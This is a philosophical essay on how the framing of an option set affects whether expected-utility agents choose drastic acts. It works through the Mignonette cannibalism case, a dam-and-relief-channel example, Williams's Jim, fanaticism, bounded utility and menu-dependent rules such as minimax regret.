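# Option-set framing and drastic action by expected-utility agents

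## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose among the acts open to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarises the orthodox rule as preferring, under uncertainty, the option with the greatest expected value. The rule ranks options on a list that somebody must first draw up. If the list holds only a terrible act and doing nothing, the terrible act may rank first even though the agent could have done something better than either. Utilitarian ethics applies a wider test, by which an act is right only if no other act open to the agent would have been better. An English criminal case of 1884 concerned a decision of this kind.

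On 5 July 1884 a wave in the South Atlantic wrecked the yacht *Mignonette*, which was sailing from England to Australia. The captain, Thomas Dudley, the mate, Edwin Stephens, a seaman named Brooks and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker, escaped in an open boat about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. According to the jury's findings, which Lord Coleridge recites in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they lived on two one-pound tins of turnips, a small turtle they caught on the fourth day, and whatever rain they could collect in their oilskin capes. They finished the turtle on the twelfth day and ate nothing for the next eight.

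On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens asked Brooks what they should do if no help came, and suggested that one of the four should die to save the rest. Brooks disagreed, and nobody consulted Parker. On 24 July Dudley proposed that they draw lots, and Brooks refused. The philosopher Chappell, in *Option Ranges*, quotes the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson's account of the argument. Dudley argued that it was better to kill one than for all to die, and Brooks and Stephens answered, "We shall see a ship tomorrow." That night Dudley tried again to persuade Stephens, pointing out that they both had wives and children, but Stephens told him to see what daylight would bring.

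No ship had appeared by daylight. On 25 July Dudley killed Parker, who was helpless from hunger and from drinking sea water. Stephens agreed to the killing and Brooks did not, but all three men fed on the body for the next four days. Brooks sighted a sail at half past six on the morning of 29 July, and Cohen's *An Unexpected Homecoming* reports that the German barque *Moctezuma* was alongside within an hour and a half. Dudley later told the customs officers at Falmouth that all three men had agreed that the killing was absolutely necessary, but Cohen points out that Brooks had opposed it throughout.

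The jurors found that the men would probably have died within those four days if they had not fed on the boy, so the rescue does not prove that Brooks was right. A ship did come, but later than Brooks and Stephens had predicted and probably too late for men who had only waited. Lord Coleridge observed that a ship might have come the next day or might never have come, and that the killing would have been useless in either case. His remark is weaker than it looks because it leaves out what happened. The ship came while the men were still alive, but late enough that the food mattered.

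Chappell counts four courses open to the crew: draw lots and kill the loser; kill the weakest; wait for the boy, Parker, to die and then eat him; or give up cannibalism and wait for rescue or death. The third is the difficult one for Dudley, because the jury found that Parker was likely to die before the others. But it also found that the men had no appreciable chance of saving life except by killing someone. These findings are consistent only if Parker's natural death would have come too late to help, since otherwise the men could have waited and eaten him without killing anyone. On Cohen's account, Dudley wanted drink as well as food, which may have been a reason not to wait, but the verdict does not address this.

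The court held that the killing was murder and sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment. According to the headnote of the fuller law report, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, a man who kills another for food is guilty even if he reasonably believes that nothing else can save him, so the ruling does not depend on his having overlooked an alternative. Some of the older writers whom the judges discussed did ask about alternatives, in connection with self-defence. Bracton, in the thirteenth century, held a killer guilty if he could have escaped without killing, and Dalton wrote that even a man facing a murderous assault must try everything else first. One can therefore object that Dudley had something better to do, or that he had no right to kill Parker whatever his alternatives were. A longer list of options has no obvious bearing on the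 second objection.

### Options and the way a choice is framed

An *option* is an act or course of action, including doing nothing, that the agent can choose at the time of decision. The *option set* contains all the options among which the agent chooses. Chappell uses "option range" for much the same idea, and distinguishes among the options an agent really has, those she believes she has, and those she considers. For example, a castaway may have a means of escape that he never thinks of, or may believe he has one that does not exist.

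A *drastic act* is one that does serious harm or is hard to reverse, and that an agent takes to prevent a greater loss or secure a greater gain. Killing Parker was drastic because it was both seriously harmful and irreversible. *Two-option framing* means presenting a choice as one between a single drastic act and inaction, whatever else the agent could do. Dudley framed his choice this way, as "kill one or all die". The word "kill" covers two of Chappell's four courses, the lottery and the killing of the weakest. Dudley also equated waiting with death and left out eating the boy after a natural death.

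Sometimes one person frames a choice that another has to make. Chappell's other example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi doctor orders a mother to pick which of her two children will live, and threatens to take both if she refuses. Chappell finds five options in the scene, including two the doctor didn't offer: the mother could offer herself in the children's place, or tell the doctor to go to hell. Neither looks likely to save anyone. An option left out of a framing can still be a poor one, so showing that the framing was too narrow does not by itself show that the choice made within it was mistaken.

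### Expected utility and the utilitarian comparison

The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this, for an act A, as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

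where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

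The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so leaving it is the better choice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change how the options rank.

The formula doesn't specify what utility measures. The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, mostly take it to measure the agent's own preferences, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure which outcomes are objectively better. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore need not be a utilitarian. For example, it could be a captain who cares only about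 his own survival.

The formula also doesn't specify where the acts come from. In the encyclopedia's set-up they must form a partition, so that in every possible situation the agent performs exactly one of them. Two-option framing usually shifts between two meanings of "do nothing". In a table with rows for "kill the boy" and "do nothing", the second row may cover every course other than killing. The acts then form a partition, but that row has no single outcome, because waiting for a ship and waiting for the boy to die can end differently. If "do nothing" means sitting still, the row has a definite outcome, but the acts don't form a partition, because the table leaves out other things the men could have done.

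The *utilitarian comparison* is the test that an act is right only if no available option has a better outcome, or a better expected outcome. Peter Singer, in a passage that Chappell quotes, asks for the course of action with "the best consequences, on balance, for all affected". An act that improves on inaction is the best available if the agent really has only two options, but it may not be if there is a third. The utilitarian and the expected-utility maximiser both look for the highest-ranked option, but the utilitarian has to rank everything the agent could do, while the maximiser ranks only the options listed in the description of the decision problem.

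Judging an act by its actual outcome can also lead to a different conclusion from judging it by its expected outcome. Suppose a ship had appeared an hour after Parker's death. Waiting would then have turned out better, but it might still have been the worse bet on the evidence available in the boat, with no sail in sight and no reasonable prospect of relief. Chappell challenges defenders of the expected version to say whose expectations count, since an agent's own may be mistaken and an all-knowing observer's would not be expectations at all. The challenge is fair, but this report avoids it by stipulating the probabilities.

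### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

The utilitarian comparison can serve as a *criterion of rightness*, an account of what makes an act right, or as a *decision procedure*, a method an agent uses to decide what to do. The criterion applies to an act whether or not anyone calculated anything. Decision procedures include comparing the likely results of a few options, following a rule and asking someone who knows more.

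Utilitarians have long denied that their criterion is also a procedure for everyday decisions. Bentham did not expect people to perform his calculation before every moral judgement. Mill compared morality to navigation, which rests on astronomy although sailors do not calculate the almanac at sea. By the utilitarian's own measure, a captain might do best to follow an absolute rule against killing any of his crew, without ever weighing the matter. The rule could occasionally lead him to an act that is not the best available, yet still produce better results overall than calculations he made while starving and with a stake in the answer.

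Bernard Williams went further and thought that a decent person does not even consider some options. He gave the example of a man who says of his business rivals, "Of course, we could have them killed", and then sets the idea aside. Williams was uneasy about this man because the idea should never have come up. A utilitarian can accept this as a point about procedure and still hold that the option exists, and that a full account of why good people's conduct is right has to include it.

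Chappell accepts that reply to Williams but denies that it rescues the theory. He argues that because option sets are indefinitely large, nobody could know that an act was the best in its set, so the criterion is as unusable as the procedure. Whether or not Chappell is right, the distinction between criterion and procedure changes what one can say against Dudley. One can argue that he did the wrong thing, by comparing the killing with everything else he could have done, or that he decided badly, because he set a deadline of one night and pressed for a killing that two of his companions had resisted and the victim had never discussed.

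### A dam and a relief channel

The lifeboat case has no probabilities, and the men's interests, the boy's illness and the law of murder all influence the reader's judgement. It is easier to calculate with a constructed case, in which a dam has a 0.3 probability of failing and killing 1,000 people. Opening a relief channel would prevent the failure, but the water from it would certainly kill 50 villagers. Utility is minus the number of deaths.

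| Option | Dam would fail if left alone (0.3) | Dam would hold if left alone (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −300 |
| Open the channel | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The agent's choice affects whether the dam fails, so the columns describe what the dam would do if left alone. Inaction scores 0.3 × (−1,000) + 0.7 × 0 = −300. Opening the channel scores −50 in both columns, so it scores −50 overall. Opening it reduces expected deaths by 250, but with probability 0.7 it kills the villagers when the dam would have held anyway.

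The utility scale rests on moral assumptions: every death counts the same, a thousand deaths are exactly twenty times as bad as fifty, and it makes no difference whether the agent kills people or fails to save them. Many people would reject the last assumption. The table has only two rows because the case offers two options, though the description of the dam doesn't rule out a third.

Does the agent choose the drastic act, and what does that depend on? Whether enlarging the option set would change the choice depends partly on *menu independence*, the property that the ranking of two options does not change when other options are added or removed, and partly on what the new options are. One of them may be *deferral*, which means waiting, gathering information or leaving the decision to someone else. Stephens was asking for deferral on the night of 24 July.

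Does the remedy work for agents that cannot list or assess all their options? Brooks, for example, could name the ship's arrival as a possibility, but nobody in the boat could work out how likely it was or when it would happen.

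## When a choice between two options favours the drastic act

Take an agent that can do only one of two things, a drastic act or nothing. The act costs c for certain. If the agent does nothing, a loss L follows with probability p, and the act would prevent it. The act's expected utility is −c and that of inaction is −pL, so the act is better when pL exceeds c, or

p > c/L

In the dam case c is 50 deaths and L is 1,000, which puts the threshold at 5%. The dam's 30% chance of failing is six times as high. At a 4% chance, doing nothing would lead to 40 expected deaths and opening the channel would still lead to 50, so an agent with the same values would leave the channel shut.

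Few drastic acts are sure to work, and some can cause the very loss that the agent fears. Let r be the probability that the loss happens even though the agent acts. The act then has an expected cost of c + rL, and it beats inaction when

p − r > c/L

The agent should therefore take the drastic act only if it reduces the probability of the loss by more than the threshold. A relief channel that works half the time cuts the dam's chance of failing from 30% to 15%, and that 15-point reduction is still enough. If the chance was only 8% to begin with, the reduction is four points and the agent should do nothing. Lord Coleridge's remark that killing Parker might have been useless concerns this reduction, which is zero in the cases he had in mind (p = r).

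### The miners

An agent that follows this rule does not favour drastic acts as such. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a case in which it does nothing, taken from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live. If they block the other, all the water reaches the miners and they all drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

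| Option | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Doing nothing saves four more lives in expectation. The rescuers are certain that it is not the best option, since blocking the right shaft would save one life more than doing nothing. The agent would block shaft A only if the probability that the miners were there rose above 90%.

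Kolodny and MacFarlane are mainly interested in a puzzle about the word "ought". It seems true that if the miners are in A we ought to block A, and that if they are in B we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, yet we plainly ought to block neither. To solve the puzzle, Kolodny and MacFarlane give up the general validity of modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that one can solve it without doing so. The rescuers can decide what to do without solving the puzzle, because leaving both shafts open has the highest expected utility, and Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most reasonable non-utilitarian theories to recommend it too.

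Another of their examples shows why the agent can't just do whatever will probably turn out best. A driver comes to a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but she should still slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the right choice could be different at the same odds. Slowing down delays her by the same few seconds in either case, but c/L is tiny when L is a collision and much larger when L is a splash of mud.

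### Why inaction gets no special weight

An expected-utility agent scores doing nothing by the same formula as every other option, although people often treat it as the neutral choice against which any act has to be justified. Doing nothing also has no natural score of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a utility scale built from an agent's preferences fixes only where options stand relative to one another, so no option has an absolute utility. Adding 300 to every figure in the dam table would give inaction a score of 0 and opening the channel 250. Adding 50 instead would give inaction −250 and the channel 0, and the agent would still make the same choice.

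The ratio c/L also describes the agent's preferences. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up her scale. Similarly, the threshold for the agent at the dam is the chance of letting a thousand people die that it considers exactly as bad as killing fifty for certain.

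Someone who counts every death alike will answer 5%, but someone who thinks killing is much worse than failing to save might answer 50%, and so will leave the channel shut when the dam has a 30% chance of failing. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore be very reluctant to act, if its preferences already include that reluctance. A utilitarian who measures outcomes by welfare alone cannot give killing this extra weight.

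### Jim and negative responsibility

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends the theory and Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams imagines that Jim, on a botanical expedition, comes upon soldiers in the square of a small South American town. They are about to shoot twenty inhabitants, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he does, the other nineteen go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun, but any such attempt would clearly get everyone killed, including him. The people against the wall are begging him to accept.

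Here c is 1 and L is 20, so the threshold is 5%, as it was at the dam, and the probability that Pedro will shoot is close to 1. Williams says that a utilitarian must find it obvious that Jim should shoot. He objects to the obviousness more than to the answer, and he traces it to *negative responsibility*, his term for the doctrine that I am as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do myself. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether I or somebody else brings them about. Williams thinks this ignores Pedro's own intentions. He says the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

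Williams's other example is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical and biological warfare but is offered a job researching it. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. The utilitarian tells George to take it. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it asks him to set aside a conviction he has built his life around when other people's plans make taking the job the act with the better outcome. He concludes that the utilitarian is wrong about George and "probably right" about Jim. He also concedes that such examples restrict the alternatives arbitrarily, and thinks this is particularly true of George's case.

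A utilitarian can answer that if Jim refuses, he is letting nineteen people die out of squeamishness. Williams replies that this begs the question. Jim's horror may express his belief that the killing is wrong, and calling it squeamishness treats it as a mere unpleasant feeling, which is how it looks to someone who is already a utilitarian. Williams also thinks that a utilitarian can't justify Jim's refusal by adding his later remorse to c. Nineteen lives outweigh one man's suffering, and if shooting was right, the remorse rests on a mistake.

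Smart makes a different charge, aimed at moral rules in general, that it is heartless to put following a rule ahead of preventing avoidable suffering. I think this is the stronger reply in Jim's case, because it doesn't depend on what Jim feels. The relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. Williams's objection is also harder to apply to the dam, where the agent's inaction would lead to a thousand deaths without anyone like Pedro choosing to kill.

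### Harm done and differences made

An older objection, that doing harm is worse than allowing it, does apply to the dam. Williams thinks the distinction is important but unclear, and likely to fail in hard cases that depend on it. If a death that the agent causes counts k times as much as one that it allows, c becomes kc and the threshold rises to kc/L. At the dam, acting kills 50 people and inaction leads to 300 expected deaths, so the agent should do nothing if k exceeds 6, while Jim should refuse if k exceeds 20.

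*Difference-making risk aversion* also tends to favour inaction, for another reason. An agent with this attitude compares each act's outcome in each possible situation with the outcome of a default, usually doing nothing, and gives shortfalls more weight than gains of the same size. Compared with doing nothing, opening the channel saves 950 lives if the dam would have failed and loses 50 if it would have held. If a life lost counts k times as much as a life saved, opening the channel scores 0.3 × 950 − 0.7 × 50k, or 285 − 35k, which is below zero once k exceeds about 8.1.

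The two attitudes have different implications for Jim. Shooting is certain to leave nineteen more people alive than refusing, so difference-making risk aversion, no matter how strong, gives him no reason to refuse. An agent averse to making a negative difference worries about acts that may backfire, while someone who objects to doing harm may object most strongly when the harm is certain.

That worry can extend to almost any act. *Better difference-making views*, an essay by a consequentialist with some sympathy for the attitude, describes two equally likely situations. In one, a tornado happens only if the agent does nothing, and in the other, only if the agent acts. The chance of a tornado is one half either way, but the agent prefers to do nothing because it gives more weight to harm it might cause than to equal harm it might avert. It would do so even if acting were slightly better overall.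 Since almost any act might have remote bad effects of this kind, the agent may end up doing very little.

The choice of default is also hard to justify if only consequences matter. Someone with a standing order to a charity can count continuing to pay as doing nothing, which gives them a reason to keep paying that is unrelated to the charity. The essay allows that a preference for inaction might still lead to better results in practice, because consequentialists may underrate the harm of breaking social norms, for example by committing financial fraud. That would make the preference a useful decision procedure, but it wouldn't show that inaction is better.

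### Large stakes and small probabilities

The threshold falls as the loss grows. For an act that kills fifty people for certain, it is:

| Deaths the act would prevent | Probability above which the act beats inaction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 20 million |

If losses can be arbitrarily large and r = 0, then for any cost c and any probability p above zero, a loss L greater than c/p would justify the act. But large stakes do not always favour drastic acts. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero, and the condition p − r > c/L comes down to whether the act lowers the probability of the loss at all. If opening the channel had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and the same chance of preventing it, the size of the disaster would be no reason to open it.

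Philosophers call the willingness to give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast *fanaticism* or *recklessness*. Jeffrey Sanford Russell states it for disasters as well as gains, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and the same is true for a large enough finite number of lives.

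Most people find it absurd to give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a chance 0.1% smaller of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks like a good one. After 50,000 of them, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night. To avoid this, you must either turn down a swap that multiplies the prize by ten at almost no extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off than when you started. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that turns down such a swap, however large the prize, *timid*. In their version with losses, the reckless agent accepts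 many years of suffering for certain to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more.

Wilkinson defends the fanatical answer partly by attacking the intuition against it. He cites studies in which jurors were equally ready to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in a hundred or one in a million. He also cites studies in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings give us reason to distrust our sense of small probabilities, but they don't show which way it errs in the donor's case.

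Recklessness causes problems even if one ignores intuition. Beckstead and Thomas point to the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on indefinitely. Its expected utility is infinite, although every prize is finite, so an expected-utility agent would give up any prize it had won to play again. They prove that something similar happens to every reckless theory that keeps transitivity and a very plausible principle of dominance. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats fanatical verdicts as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory and argues for a more moderate theory. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney proposes a compromise in which the agent's preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

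### What bounded utility changes

An expected-utility maximiser can avoid recklessness if its utilities are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad it can rate an outcome. Suppose the utility of D deaths is −100,000 × D/(D + 100,000). Fifty deaths then score almost exactly −50, but no disaster can score below −100,000. The threshold probability for an act that kills fifty people therefore never falls below about 1 in 2,000, however large the disaster at stake.

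The same agent behaves strangely when the probabilities are high. Offered a drastic act that would kill a million people to prevent a 90% chance of a billion deaths, it would do nothing. A million deaths score about −90,900 and a billion score about −99,990, so a 90% chance of a billion deaths scores about −89,990, which is slightly better than the score for acting. If the agent counted every death equally, it would act at any probability above 0.1%. Beckstead and Thomas regard this sort of risk-seeking as the least plausible part of timidity about losses. They also doubt that badness has a limit at all, since further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. A bound on utility is therefore a poor safeguard against drastic acts, because although it stops the agent from acting on remote possibilities, it can also stop it from acting when a very large disaster is likely.

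A bound also makes the choice depend on events that the agent cannot affect. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection. Suppose ten million people died in an ancient disaster and the agent includes them in D. The lowest possible threshold for killing fifty people then falls from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200,000, so whether to open a relief channel today could depend on what an archaeologist finds. Counting only the deaths that the agent's choice affects avoids this, but then the agent is again measuring its acts by the difference they make.

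### The politician's syllogism

The British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* mocked an argument now known as the politician's syllogism: "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore we must do it." The argument is invalid because its first premise does not specify which thing must be done. The miners case is a counterexample, because the rescuers know that blocking one of the shafts would be better than blocking neither, yet on their evidence blocking shaft A is worse than doing nothing.

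The agent at the dam has a better argument, because it has compared opening the channel with doing nothing and found that opening it leads to 250 fewer expected deaths. It can validly infer that doing nothing is not the best option, but to conclude that it should open the channel, it also needs the premise that no other available option is better. When Smart explains how a utilitarian chooses between two acts, he supplies such a premise by first supposing that they are the only acts possible. Nothing in the two-row table supports that premise for the dam.

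## How adding options changes an expected-utility choice

Suppose the agent at the dam can also evacuate the people who live below it. Two hospital patients would die during the move, and if the dam then failed, the flood would kill another 20 people who had stayed behind. Evacuation has an expected utility of −2 − 0.3 × 20 = −8, while opening the channel still has −50 and doing nothing still has −300. The agent therefore evacuates and leaves the channel shut, although it would still open the channel if the only alternative were doing nothing.

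The example illustrates menu independence, because adding an option changed the choice but not the relative ranking of the two old options. The economist Amartya Sen made this idea precise with two conditions, which Kowalczyk (2020) calls contraction consistency and expansion consistency in *Persons, Populations, and Value*.

- *Contraction (property α):* if an agent may choose x from a set, it may also choose x from any smaller set that still contains x.
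- *Expansion (property β):* if an agent may choose x and may choose y from a set, then from any larger set it may choose both or neither.

Ranking sprinters by their best times satisfies both conditions. The fastest woman in the world is also the fastest in her country, and if two women tie for fastest in a country, either both are the fastest in the world or neither is.

Expected-utility choice satisfies conditions α and β for the same reason. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, an option's score depends only on its own outcomes and their probabilities, and the agent may choose x from a set if nothing in the set scores higher. If nothing in the whole set scores higher than x, nothing in any subset containing x does either, which proves α. If the agent may choose either x or y from a set, their scores are equal, so any added option that scores higher than one also scores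 higher than the other, which proves β.

The proof assumes that adding an option doesn't change the scores of the existing ones. But an offer can give the agent new information. If an official mentions that buses are standing by to evacuate the valley, the agent may infer that the engineers are worried and raise its estimate of the dam's chance of failing. Kowalczyk notes that Sen himself, among others, described cases in which α looks doubtful. Offers that convey information are one source of such cases. They don't count against expected utility, because the agent has learned something about the dam and would have to revise its scores however it had learned this.

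### What the comparison with inaction can settle

If an agent may choose a drastic act from a large set that includes doing nothing, then by α it may also choose that act when doing nothing is the only other option. The drastic act must therefore score at least as high as inaction to be chosen from any set that includes inaction. The evacuation shows that this condition is not sufficient.

Two-option framing can thus make a drastic act look best when it isn't, though a drastic act that is best will still look best. The framing can also make doing nothing look better than it should. For example, at a 4% chance of failure, the agent that leaves the channel shut can expect 40 deaths, although evacuating would reduce the expected number to 2.8.

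A new option changes the agent's choice only if it scores higher than the options the agent already had. Suppose an evacuation would leave 300 people in the path of the water, not 20. Evacuating then scores −2 − 0.3 × 300 = −92, so the agent still opens the channel, which scores −50. The two options tie when 2 + 0.3 × b = 50, where b is the number of people left behind, so evacuation is the better choice only if b is below 160.

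One can also hold b fixed and vary the probability. If an alternative costs a for certain and a further b when the dam fails, a drastic act with a certain cost of c beats it when

p > (c − a)/b

For inaction, a is 0 and b is L, so the threshold is c/L, or 5% at the dam. The evacuation that leaves 300 people behind raises the threshold to 48/300, or 16%. An evacuation that leaves only 20 behind raises it to 240%, so the agent would not open the channel at any probability. By α, extra options can shrink but never widen the range of probabilities at which an agent chooses a given drastic act.

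Added options can, however, include a drastic act. Suppose the engineers find that they could divert the water onto a building site, where it would certainly kill five workers.

| Option | Deaths if the dam would fail if left alone (0.3) | Deaths if it would hold (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | −300 |
| Evacuate, leaving 300 behind | 302 | 2 | −92 |
| Open the channel | 50 | 50 | −50 |
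| Evacuate, leaving 20 behind | 22 | 2 | −8 |
| Divert the water onto the site | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The agent now diverts the water, even if it could carry out the better evacuation. The option added earlier led it to give up a drastic act, but this one leads it to commit a different one. At a 4% chance of failure, an agent that can't evacuate and would otherwise have left the channel shut will divert the water if it can, killing the five workers.

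Adding options therefore doesn't reliably make an expected-utility agent's choice less drastic. If the agent's estimates are correct, the expected utility of its choice never falls, because all the original options are still available. But an agent that overestimates an added option can choose it over a better one.

### Minimax regret

Some decision rules score an option by comparing it with the others in the set, so adding an option can reverse the order of two existing ones. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is the best known. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far its payoff falls short of the best available payoff in that state. An agent that follows the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities.

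Suppose two states are equally likely. A drastic act, A, has a utility of 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and doing nothing, B, has utilities of 6 and 5. A more extreme act, C, then becomes available, with utilities of −10 and 14.

| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drastic) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
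| B (do nothing) | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 9 |
| C (more extreme) | −10 | 14 | 2 | – | 16 |

Without C, a minimax-regret agent chooses B, which is doing nothing. Adding C raises the best result in state 2 from 10 to 14, which adds 4 to the regret of both A and B in that state. B's largest regret rises from 5 to 9. A's stays at 6 because it occurs in state 1, where C doesn't change the best result. The agent therefore switches to A, the drastic act, even though it doesn't choose C. An expected-utility agent chooses B with or without C.

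Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners use minimax regret even though it depends on the option set. Planners of energy networks or flood defences have to look decades ahead, and often nobody can agree on probabilities, such as those for how much of Britain's domestic heating will run on hydrogen. A planner who minimised the worst possible cost could end up choosing a plan only because it does slightly better in one disastrous scenario. Minimax regret avoids this by giving weight to the scenarios in which the decision matters. But Anderson and Zachary warn that its dependence on the option set leaves the decision open to gaming when a planner chooses among projects from several firms.

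Minimax regret can produce cyclic preferences when an agent compares options in pairs. Suppose three options have utilities of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) across three states. Between the first two, the agent's largest possible regret is 2 if it chooses (0, 1, 3) and 3 if it chooses (1, 3, 0), so it prefers (0, 1, 3). By the same reasoning, it prefers (1, 3, 0) to (3, 0, 1), and (3, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 3).

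According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding a dominated option, one that some other option matches or beats in every state, never changes a minimax-regret choice. C could reverse the choice above only because it gave the best result in state 2. The same paper defends a rule that compares each option with the worst available result in each state and favours the option whose smallest margin is largest. Under this rule, adding a dominated option can change the choice. With only A and B in the set, each is the worst option in one state, so both have a smallest margin of 0 and they tie. Adding an option with utilities of −3 and 4, which is worse than both in both states, breaks the tie in favour of A, because A's smallest margin becomes 3 and B's becomes 1.

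The dependence on the option set comes from measuring options against one another, not from caution alone. An agent that maximises its *maxmin expected utility* scores each option by its lowest expected utility across a range of probabilities, so removing one option never changes the order of the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) compares this rule with regret minimisation, using a player called Ida. As a regret minimiser, Ida is indifferent among three of her four actions, but when one of the three is withdrawn, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. No single preference ordering can represent these choices.

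An agent's choices can be menu-independent without maximising expected utility. The maxmin expected utility rule is menu-independent, but it violates a separate independence condition among Anscombe and Aumann's axioms for expected utility, as *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) recounts.

An agent can also take regret into account without new options changing how it ranks the existing ones, if it averages regret across states. Lim and Park (2026) explain why in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. With a single set of probabilities, an option's expected regret equals the expected utility of having the best option in every state, minus the option's own expected utility. The first term is the same for every option, so the option with the least expected regret has the highest expected utility. In the example, A and B have expected regrets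 of 3 and 2.5, and adding C raises both by 2, so B still has the lower expected regret.

### Expected comparative utility

Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, accepts that rational preferences follow expected utility but argues that choices should follow *expected comparative utility*. To calculate it for an option, he subtracts the utility of the best other option from that option's utility in each state, weights each difference by the state's probability, and adds the results. In a state where an option is best, its regret is zero, but Robert's measure also counts its lead over the second-best option.

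With a finite number of states and finite utilities, expected comparative utility always agrees with expected utility when there are two options, but may disagree when there are three or more. An option's expected comparative utility is its expected lead in the states where it is best, minus its expected regret. Since minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising expected utility, Robert's agent in effect ranks options by expected utility plus expected lead. Adding an option can eliminate another option's lead and so change the ranking.

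This can produce a drastic choice in the dam case. Suppose an evacuation would leave 150 people behind, giving it an expected utility of −47, against −50 for the channel. If these are the only options, Robert's agent evacuates, because the expected comparative utility is 3 for evacuation and −3 for the channel. If the agent can also do nothing, it opens the channel. Doing nothing is a terrible option overall, but if the dam would have held, it kills nobody, while evacuating kills two. Evacuation's 48-life lead over the channel in that state therefore no longer counts, and its expected comparative utility falls to −32. The channel's 102-life lead over evacuation in the state where the dam would fail still counts, so the channel scores −4.4.

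The philosopher Paul Bartha put a similar objection to Robert. An assassin prefers a dagger to poison, which would be less effective in two of the three places where he may find his victim. He then notices a second, slightly more awkward dagger in his kit. By Robert's rule he should now use the poison, because the second dagger is nearly as good as the first, so the first loses most of its lead.

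Robert had answered an earlier version, about pressing a button with either the left or the right finger, by insisting that one should list every option in equal detail. An agent that can press the red button with either finger can also press the green one with either finger, and listing all four acts restores the original verdict. That reply doesn't work for the assassin, who has only one kind of poison. Robert concedes that the verdict is counterintuitive but accepts it because of his general argument that the option one rationally prefers may not be the one most worth choosing.

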